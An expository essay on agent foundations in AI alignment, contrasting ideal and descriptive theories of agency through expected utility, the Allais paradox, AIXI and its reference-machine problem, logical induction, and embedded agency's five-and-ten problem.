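# Ideal and descriptive models of agency in alignment theory

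## What a theory of agents is for

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, and whose behaviour an observer can explain by its goals. People and chess programs fit this definition. Arguably, so do bacteria, markets and the AI systems that companies now train to carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They are particularly interested in agents because many of the disasters they study begin with a powerful agent pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have. In one part of the field, agent foundations, researchers try to work out mathematically what an agent is.

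Some researchers working on a theory of agents ask what a perfect agent would be in principle, whether or not one exists. Others study existing agents and ask what they have in common, how to distinguish an agent from its surroundings, and how to tell what its goals are. The choice between these questions affects which theorems are worth proving. The same division arose decades earlier in decision theory, the study of choice shared by philosophers, economists and psychologists, and a few gambles are enough to illustrate it.

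### Expected utility in one gamble

Suppose an agent can either take £40 or toss a coin that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays £50 on average, so an agent that cared only about average money would toss. Most people do not value money quite that way. Decision theorists allow for this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose this agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 60 for £40 and 100 for £100, so the first £40 matters more to it than the next £60.

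The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and the sure £40 has an expected utility of 60. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, so this agent takes the £40.

Now suppose the agent can look at the coin before choosing. A stamp on the rim shows whether the coin is fair or biased to land heads 70 per cent of the time. Tossing the biased coin has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is more than the 60 from taking the £40. The agent therefore does best to toss if the stamp shows a bias and to take the £40 if it does not. This rule is a policy, which gives the agent's action for each history of observations. The history here is one glance at a coin, but the same definition applies to a robot whose history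 might be several hours of camera footage.

The theory does not fix the utility numbers. An agent with 0, 30 and 100 for the same three outcomes would toss the fair coin, and no decision theorist would call that irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as the orthodox normative theory and also as a minimal one, which leaves open whether the agent's desires are good. A single choice between two gambles therefore seldom shows that an agent fails to maximise expected utility, since some set of numbers usually fits it. Several choices together can show this, because the same numbers have to fit them all.

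### A standard of choice and a description of choosers

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles and claimed that no utility numbers could fit the choices many people would make. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later tried problems of the same type on students and university staff. The table gives four of the problems from *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). The choices were hypothetical. The sums are in Israeli pounds, and a typical family at the time lived on about 3,000 a month.

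| Problem | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (72 subjects) | 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, nothing with probability 0.01 | 18% |
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 (the same 72) | 2,500 with probability 0.33, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| 2 | 2,400 with probability 0.34, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| 3 (95 subjects) | 4,000 with probability 0.80, otherwise nothing | 20% |
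| 3 | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| 4 (the same 95) | 4,000 with probability 0.20, otherwise nothing | 65% |
| 4 | 3,000 with probability 0.25, otherwise nothing | 35% |

Each majority looks sensible alone. To see why they clash, write u(x) for the utility of winning x and set u(0) at 0. An expected utility maximiser who takes the sure 2,400 in Problem 1 must have

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400).

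Subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500). But an expected utility maximiser who chooses the 2,500 in Problem 2 must have 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400), so no utility function fits both choices. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from each option. Any expected utility maximiser obeys a principle of independence, under which a part shared by two options makes no difference to which is better. The majority in Problem 1 seem to have cared a great deal about the last one per cent, the difference between a certain win and a nearly certain one.

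The choices in Problems 3 and 4 conflict in a similar way. Problem 4 is Problem 3 with every chance of winning divided by four. Preferring the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 requires valuing 3,000 at more than 0.8 of the value of 4,000, but preferring the less likely 4,000 in Problem 4 requires valuing 3,000 at less than that.

Expected utility theory is therefore false as a description of these subjects. It could still be correct as a standard, because a rule about how people should choose does not become wrong when people break it. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underlie the modern theory, gave the pair of answers it forbids when Allais tried such a problem on him in 1952. He thought it over, decided that he had made a mistake, and changed his choice. Allais held that Savage's first answers were reasonable and that the axiom was wrong. They disagreed about what Savage ought to have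 chosen, and counting how many other people chose the same way could not have settled that without some further argument.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility theory still has wide support among specialists as an account of how people ought to choose, but few now think it adequately describes how people actually choose.

The accuracy of a description depends on how many people made each choice, and other researchers have collected new counts. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The contrasts between Problems 1 and 2 and between Problems 3 and 4 held in every country. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, and on Problem 4 alone the pooled sample split almost evenly, 51 per cent to 49.

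That is a strong replication of those particular problems, but it is weaker evidence about other problems than one might think. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reviews data from 81 experiments and calls the effect "a fragile empirical finding". The effect tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary and the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky gambles split the probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. Prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 are about as close together as experimenters have ever made them. In a laboratory study with small prizes by Huck and Müller, discussed in the same paper, only 5 per cent of subjects violated expected utility when the money was hypothetical and 8 per cent when it was real. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann,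 2022) reports a similar dependence on design for problems like 3 and 4, across 39 articles. Expected utility therefore does badly on some kinds of gamble and quite well on others, and someone who wants to predict choices needs to know which kind is involved.

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's replacement for expected utility, people measure outcomes as gains and losses and give probabilities weights that differ from the probabilities themselves. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of choices in the 19-country data, against about 44 per cent for expected utility. This margin slightly overstates its advantage because, as Ruggeri and colleagues point out, any choice that conforms to expected utility also conforms to some version of prospect theory, so prospect theory could not have accounted for fewer choices. Such looseness is a defect in a standard, which is supposed to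 rule things out, but it can be worth accepting in a description.

### Wentworth's question

In a short 2019 post, *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave two reasons to want a theory of agency. The first is to design artificial agents. AI systems will probably behave like agents, so researchers need to know how to build an agent that performs well in as many environments as possible, and that can reason about itself and modify itself without losing its goals. The second is to describe existing agents, especially humans. If an AI system is to model people as agents, researchers need to explain how something made of atoms can want things, and how to reliably infer its wants and its world model (whatever in an agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions) from physical measurements.

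The central point of Wentworth's post is that designing agents and describing them call for different theorems. A designer looks for an existence proof, starting from a list of desirable properties and finding a design that has them all. Someone describing agents looks for a characterisation result, which proves that every system meeting some condition must have a certain form or some further property.

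Designers and describers therefore prefer opposite kinds of assumptions. A designer needs only one agent that works, so the properties on the list should be as strong as possible, even if many other agents lack them. A describer wants a result that covers cats, companies and neural networks, so its condition must be one that such things actually meet. Wentworth accepts that properties of this sort may be weak, provided they are realistic. A single system that meets the condition but lacks the predicted form refutes a characterisation result, whereas agents that lack the desired properties cannot refute an existence proof, however many there are.

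Savage's theorem shows that the logical form of a result is not enough to make it useful for description. He proved that an agent's preferences obey a short list of axioms if and only if some utility function and assignment of probabilities represent them, meaning that the agent ranks its options by expected utility. (Preferences that one utility function can represent are called coherent.) This is a characterisation result, since it covers every agent that obeys the axioms. But the majority choices in the table violate a consequence of the axioms. The condition is too strong for the people who made those choices, and a describer learns only that no utility function fits them. A designer can still use the theorem as a specification, because a system built to obey the axioms will have a known form whatever people do.

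Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method by which a reasoner with limited computing power can eventually reach sensible beliefs about mathematical statements. He considers it a major step forward for designing agents but mostly unhelpful for describing existing ones, because bacteria, cats and, more debatably, humans probably have nothing like it inside them.

He divides the open questions the same way. How to detect agents in an environment, how to recover their goals, and whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture are questions mainly for the describer. A designer who assembles an agent part by part already knows its architecture. Anyone studying an agent they did not build faces a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws for humans. The modest claim is that people choose as if they had utilities and probabilities. The bolder claim is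 that they really have desires and degrees of belief, which produce their choices. A utility function that merely summarises behaviour might support a prediction about the next choice of the same sort, but finding the goal inside the system, and perhaps changing it, would require the bolder claim to be true.

Wentworth's interest in description is clearest in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Certain theorems seem to show that if nobody can extract free money from a system by trading with it, the system must be an expected utility maximiser. Efficient financial markets are systems of that kind, so Wentworth asked what the market's utility function is. Treating the market as one agent with one set of preferences would have made it far simpler to predict. He then came across a result in economics, the non-existence of a representative agent,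 which means that even an ideal market need not have a utility function. The market looked like an agent and passed the usual test, but the standard model of an agent did not fit it. A designer could ignore the mismatch and build something else, but Wentworth wanted a model that fit the market.

### Two branches and their names

Four years later Matt MacDermott, then in a training programme for alignment theorists, made much the same distinction within the published work. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (MacDermott, 2023) treats agent foundations as two increasingly separate bodies of research, with different aims and different hoped-for uses.

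His normative branch tries to establish how one would build an ideal agent in principle. Its typical work is *Embedded Agency* (2019), where the model called AIXI, a mathematically perfect agent that stands outside its world, serves partly as a foil. The aim there is to understand an agent that is a part of its world as well as one can already understand AIXI. MacDermott places three lines of research under the same heading:

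- decision theory, in the sense of how a rational agent should connect its choices with their results;
- logical induction;
- infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason and act when the true state of affairs is too complicated to be among one's hypotheses.

The descriptive branch studies the agents that people encounter in practice. MacDermott's leading example is *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, a series of posts in which Wentworth tries to prove that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably does so by searching over an internal world model. MacDermott also includes shard theory, an informal account in which the goals of people and trained AI systems consist of many separate desires that different situations activate. Andrew Critch's *Boundaries* posts, which formally define the border between an organism and its surroundings,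 also belong here, as does the paper *Discovering Agents*, which offers a test for whether a system is an agent.

The examples show that the division between ideal and descriptive models is not one between theorists and experimenters. In economics the describers mostly ran experiments, but in alignment both branches use a lot of mathematics. The essay *Agent foundations* describes the work as an attempt to understand a real-world phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical methods. The division is not by topic either. Wentworth came to embedded agents, the subject of MacDermott's typical normative work, because he wanted to describe organisms, neural networks and markets. He thought that most of the people working on embedded agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this research began, were more interested in design, and he suspected that many of his disagreements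 with them came from that difference.

Describing agents and designing one seem to be different tasks. Leo Gao, commenting on MacDermott's post, pointed to a paper that argues description is just the harder version of design, since the designer has to understand one agent and the describer has to understand them all. MacDermott replied that building a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, and that one could attempt the summary without knowing the rules. This seems right, and Wentworth's trade-off explains why. Knowing everything about every agent would include what the designer needs to know, but describers settle for a few facts about a great many agents, and those facts might not help anyone build a good one.

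In a more hostile comment on the same post, a reader called DragonGod says they think the normative branch is largely misguided. On this view, which learning methods work well is an empirical question that depends on what our universe is like, and a theory developed without data will mostly fail to describe the systems that matter. Expected utility maximisation may also be foreign to the way intelligence works in practice. Savage's change of mind partly answers this, since an ideal can be correct even if nobody lives up to it. But the complaint is about usefulness, and if no system that anyone can build comes near the ideal, a correct account of it might not help with the systems people do build. MacDermott thinks there is a reasonable case that the ideal is much easier to understand than agency in practice, and that understanding it would supply most of the insight. Neither of them can settle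 by definition how much of the ideal carries over to real systems.

Alignment researchers use "normative", "prescriptive" and "ideal" for nearly the same kind of theory, but some decision theorists distinguish between normative and prescriptive theory. In the introductory post *Decision Theory*, for instance, normative theory concerns how ideal agents should decide, prescriptive theory how real agents should decide, and descriptive theory how real agents do decide. This distinction matters because good advice for an agent with limited cognitive ability and time may differ from what a perfect reasoner would do. But alignment research under any of these labels is nearly always about the perfect reasoner. The clearest names are therefore "ideal-agent theory" for research on what a perfect agent would be in principle, and "descriptive theory" for research on what agents found in the world are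 like and how to recognise them.

The research group Dovetail's reference page *Ideal agent* calls the utility maximiser the most common model of an ideal agent, but the group doesn't expect there to be a single ideal. The best agent without limits, the best agent that a computer could run at all, and the best that could run in a reasonable time need not resemble one another. There may be no best computable agent, because for every computable agent another might do slightly better, just as there is no largest fraction below pi. A claim about the ideal agent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the limits on the agent and the range of environments.

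Wentworth and MacDermott both think the branches have a lot in common, and Wentworth sees a huge overlap in their theoretical problems. Designers and describers both need to explain how an agent can model a world that is larger than itself and contains it, and neither can assume a ready-made boundary between the agent and everything else. MacDermott thinks many of the insights in *Embedded Agency* apply directly to description, although the names of its problems suit the search for an ideal. He also expects both branches to clarify basic concepts, and both have to decide which parts of the world count as the same agent. The experimenters who used the gambles above didn't face that question, because each subject was one person with one answer sheet, clearly separate from the gamble.

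## Proofs that an ideal agent exists

An expected utility maximiser needs probabilities. The agent with the coin could read them off a stamp on the rim, but an agent in an unfamiliar place has no such source. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a way to supply probabilities for any environment that a computer could simulate, and he called the resulting agent AIXI. In 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a comparable method for beliefs about mathematics, where a reasoner lacks time to calculate rather than evidence. Both results are existence proofs. The AIXI proof turned out to establish less than it seemed to, and the proof for mathematical beliefs produces a method far too slow to use.

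### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess the reward might be 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can before its lifetime ends at cycle m.

If the agent knew how its environment responds to every action, it could calculate the best plan. AIXI is not given this information, so it considers every computer program that might be the environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This combines Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for simple hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff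 had combined them in 1964 to predict sequences of symbols, and Hutter extended the approach to include actions.

The simplest version of the rule, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits on one line, is easier to read on two:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

W = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

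| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | The reference machine, a computer that can run any program; in effect, a choice of programming language |
| q | One program, a candidate for the environment |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) | What q prints when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| W | The total weight of the programs that print exactly this history of observations and rewards |
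| rₖ + … + rₘ | The reward from now until the end of the agent's life |
| Σ(oₖrₖ) | A sum over everything the environment might return in cycle k |
| max(aₖ) | The highest value any action in cycle k can achieve; "arg max" gives the action that achieves it |

The sums average over what might happen, and the maximisations pick the best response to it. The two alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next, so its plan can branch. Learning needs no separate step, because a program that would have printed something other than what the agent has seen adds nothing to W and so drops out of every later calculation.

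In a toy version, the agent has two buttons, presses one in each of two cycles, and gets a reward of 1 or 0 each time. Only three programs could be the environment.

| Program | Length | Weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/16 | The left button always pays 1 and the right button 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 2/16 | The right button always pays 1 and the left button 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | Neither button pays in the first cycle; in the second the left button pays 1 and the right button 0 |

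If the agent presses left first and program A is the environment, it gets 1, learns that the environment is A, and presses left again for a total of 2. If it gets nothing, B and C remain. B has more weight, so the agent presses right next, which gives 1 under B and 0 under C. Starting on the left therefore scores 2 × 4/16 + 1 × 2/16 + 0 × 1/16 = 10/16. If the agent presses right first, it gets a total of 2 under B. If it gets nothing, A and C remain, and both give 1 for pressing left next. Starting on the right scores 2 × 2/16 + 1 × 4/16 + 1 × 1/16 = 9/16, so the agent starts on the left.

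If the left button gives no reward, the agent rules out A. The remaining weights of 2/16 and 1/16 give B a probability of two thirds and C one third, so the agent switches to the right button. Without this observation, it would have preferred the left button in the second cycle too, by a weight of 5/16 to 2/16. AIXI updates and chooses in the same way, but with infinitely many programs and over many more cycles.

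### In what sense AIXI is the best

Given a reference machine, AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy, averaged over all computable environments with the weights above. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI scores highest by construction. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. As AIXI acts in a computable environment, its forecasts of the reward its own behaviour will bring converge on the truth. Hutter introduced the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he claimed strong arguments that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

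Nobody can run it, because finding W requires knowing what every program prints, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs those are. A computer could still run more and more programs for longer and longer, revising its answer as it goes. If the revisions eventually settle on the right answer, mathematicians call the problem limit computable, even though nobody can tell when the answer has settled.

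Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no amount of ordinary computing approaches it and it cannot guide practical research. Hutter had described AIXI with a fixed lifetime as limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved that the standard version, which has an endless future in which later rewards count for less, is not limit computable, at least for some reference machines. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and although either would then do, proving that they are equal is very hard. The other is that the usual definition of an action's value considers only futures in which the environment never stops responding, which no finite computation can confirm. Leike and Hutter show that an agent is limit computable if it uses a slightly different definition of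 value and accepts actions whose value is within some small margin of the best.

Hutter also designed a bounded version, AIXItl. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) describes it as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time t and program length l. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l, and for programs of only 125 bytes (1,000 bits), 2^l is about 10^301. Much cruder approximations do run on real computers. By 2012, one had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

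### The choice of reference machine

The formula does not specify the universal machine U. An environment that has a short program on one machine may need a long one on another, so the weights depend on which machine is chosen. The choice hardly matters for prediction, because when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Hutter treated the choice as similarly harmless for AIXI and allowed "any reasonable U".

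*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI may never recover from a bad choice of initial weights on possible environments. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can learn from its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the initial weights make some action look terrible, the agent will avoid that action and never find out that the weights were wrong.

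Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior, a prior being the set of weights an agent starts with. It takes any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", and pairs it with an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Because the environment is computable, some program produces it, and there is a reference machine on which that program is short enough to receive most of the prior's weight.

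Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose the hell environment has a weight of 1 and the ordinary mixture of environments has a weight of ε = 0.01. The agent then assigns hell a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. Suppose also that the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 each time and the right lever would in fact give 1. The agent expects 0.2 from pulling left but at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01, from pulling right, because the right lever gives a reward only if hell is not real. It therefore pulls left. Both hypotheses predicted the result, so the probability of hell stays at about 99 per cent and the agent pulls left again. It will continue to do so until it expects a reward of less than 0.01 from the left lever.

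AIXI can get stuck on almost any policy. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, it can get stuck predicting only every third digit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem because threats about the distant future don't affect its choices. The problem also disappears in a class of environments where the agent can recover from any mistake, provided it looks further and further ahead as it ages.

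In a second construction, the indifference prior, the reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits throughout a finite lifetime. Every action then has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

These constructions undermine the optimality claims. On the Legg–Hutter measure, AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI remains Pareto optimal, but only because every policy is, including one that always takes the same action. For any policy and any rival, there is a simple environment where rewards depend on what the agent does at the first point where the two differ. The agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it takes the policy's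 action and 0 forever if it takes the rival's, so no rival can do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. An obvious proposal would require that the machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short translation program. A dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. With ε at 0.01, seven bits are enough to run the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the length depends mostly on how long it takes to describe the standard machine and the policy, and a policy such as "always pull the left lever" takes little space to describe. In any case, the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

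Adding exploration helps more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes acts only to gain information, and in the long run its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also strange, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into an inescapable trap, where the best possible performance may be very poor and easy to achieve.

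Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard. That seems a little generous. It remains true that each reference machine has an optimal policy. But expected utility theory already told an agent what to do once it had its probabilities, and AIXI's distinctive contribution was supposed to be the right probabilities to start from. Hutter called the theory parameterless. It has one parameter, the reference machine, and a bad enough setting yields an agent that does almost nothing. AIXI is therefore better understood as a family of ideals, one for each machine, and someone who wants to call a member of the family the ideal agent still has to defend the machine. (Its position outside the world it models is a separate difficulty.)

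### Beliefs about a far digit of pi

AIXI can also do any amount of arithmetic instantly, and so can the ideal reasoner in ordinary probability theory. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of whatever implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as certain of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not done the calculation would more sensibly give a 10 per cent probability that it is a 7, but the theory does not explain why.

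*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats beliefs as prices to prove that an ideal reasoner exists. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 10 cents for "this digit is a 7" means that the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

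Each trader is a computer program that takes the prices so far as input each day and outputs a list of purchases and sales. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also change smoothly with the prices. This rule deals with statements like "this statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents". If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would buy or sell at every price. When its orders change smoothly, there is a price between its buying and selling ranges at which it does neither.

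A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem has been proved, each 50-cent share is worth a dollar, so the trader's profits grow without limit while the amount it risks stays bounded. The logical induction criterion is that no trader with polynomial running time exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy it is called a logical inductor. An older argument for ordinary probability theory forbids beliefs that let an opponent construct any set of bets the reasoner is sure to lose. The logical induction criterion is weaker because it considers only opponents who can find their bets efficiently.

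The existence theorem is that for every process of deduction, some computer program produces prices that satisfy the criterion. The proof builds the program in three steps.

1. Take a single trader. On day n, search through possible lists of prices until one turns up at which the trader's orders could earn at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements are true. The smoothness rule guarantees that such prices exist. The trader's total gain can then never reach $1.
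2. Combine all the traders into one. The program goes through every trader with polynomial running time, adding more of them each day. It gives each a fixed budget and gives later ones a smaller share of the total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could exploit it too.
3. Each day, set the prices against the combined trader as in step 1. It can never gain as much as $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no single trader does.

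Many properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs tend to show that a trader could make endless profits from a reasoner without the property. For example, suppose the statement for day n is that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the positions grow so fast that the reasoner has to price each statement long before it could calculate the digit. Assume that no efficient method picks out the sevens better than chance. If the price stayed near 20 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait until deduction settled that digit, and then sell another. It would have to pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, so it would make about ten cents a share on average. If the price stayed near 5 cents, it could profit by buying instead. The price of each new statement must therefore approach 10 cents. By a similar argument, the prices of the ten possible values of a digit come to add up to a dollar.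 Once deduction settles a given digit, the price of its statement moves to zero or a dollar.

Another property, provability induction, concerns statements that are all true but hard to prove. Imagine a program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Anyone can check a single case by running the program, but each case takes far longer than the last. For large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain of the nth case by day n, however long the check would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

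These theorems guarantee that for any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but they don't limit how late that day comes. The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation. For each list of prices it tries, it checks every combination of true and false for the traded statements, and 300 statements have about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Giving the traders a stricter time limit would produce a faster but less capable reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they point out that the algorithm forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

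### From an ideal to a cat

An existence proof shows that a list of desirable properties contains no hidden contradiction. This was in doubt for reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. An earlier proposal by Hutter and others had attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method could even approximate it. After 2016 researchers knew that a single program could extrapolate patterns, give sensible odds on digits of pi and hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox. AIXI offers a similar but weaker benefit. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter argues that AIXI reduces the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones, much as quantum electrodynamics is a complete theory of chemistry that chemists cannot use for most calculations. The comparison is imperfect because AIXI leaves some choices to its designer,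 while physicists cannot choose the laws of physics.

Neither proof gives any reason to expect such a reasoner in nature, which was Wentworth's point about bacteria and cats. The logical induction theorems about beliefs are characterisation results in form, because they cover every reasoner that meets the criterion and not just the one that Garrabrant and colleagues built. They still do not answer the objection, because they do not apply to a cat, which puts no prices on mathematical statements.

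Humans are the more debatable case, since people do give odds on conjectures. But nobody could tell by observation whether a person meets the criterion, because it concerns profits over infinitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Even a lifetime of foolish bets on the digits of pi would therefore be compatible with the criterion, so betting sensibly is no evidence that a person meets it. Someone who gives a 10 per cent probability to a particular value for a distant digit agrees with the logical inductor, but may only have noticed that there are ten possible digits.

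## Agents that are part of the world they model

AIXI interacts with its environment only through its actions and the observations and rewards it receives. Nothing in the environment can damage AIXI, read its code or build a copy of it. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game through a screen and affects it through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

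Emmy, an example of an embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change. No clear boundary separates her from it, and a copy of her elsewhere might make the same choices she does. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself. She is also made of the same sort of parts as everything else, and some of them might work against her. AIXI has none of these problems, partly because it is uncomputable while all the environments it considers are computable. LessWrong's reference page *Embedded Agency* notes that Solomonoff induction and much of Bayesian theory also rely on this separation between agent and world.

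Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems:

- decision theory, or how to choose an action when the choice is itself a fact about the world;
- embedded world-models, or how to think about a world larger than oneself;
- robust delegation, or how to create a more capable successor that keeps one's goals;
- subsystem alignment, or how to stop one's own parts from pursuing goals of their own.

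### Five dollars or ten

Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to scores and choose the presses with the highest score. Emmy has no such function. She will take only one action, and if she knows her own source code, she may be able to work out in advance which one. It is then unclear what she means when she says another action would have been worse.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program A and the universe is a program U, and each can refer to the other's code. U outputs 10 if A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5. Before choosing, A spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

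(if A outputs 5, then U outputs x) and (if A outputs 10, then U outputs y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. Since the ten is plainly worth more, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five.

The argument uses two facts about logic. First, an "if … then" sentence in this kind of logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is true whenever its first part is false. Second, by Löb's theorem (1955), a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

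Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A's search will then find a proof of P. Because 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
3. U therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true. A does not output 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning used nothing but the code of A and U, so the proof system can carry it out too.
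5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, because P is true. The sentence "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10" is also true and follows directly from the universe's code. Both can be true because A never outputs 10. The problem is using such sentences to compare options. Once an agent rejects an option, every "if" sentence that assumes the agent takes that option becomes true, including the one that led the agent to reject it. Thinking longer doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

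This program takes the ten by default and looks only for reasons to take the five. A fairer program would look for any proof that gives values to both actions, starting with the shortest, and then take the action with the higher value. It would take the ten here, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe's code so that it pays the same amounts in a much more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer and the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

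An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, this is 0/0. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the ratio is defined but can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that many other things would probably go wrong in that case. It therefore concludes that going right is dangerous. If that is why it always goes left, its reasoning has failed.

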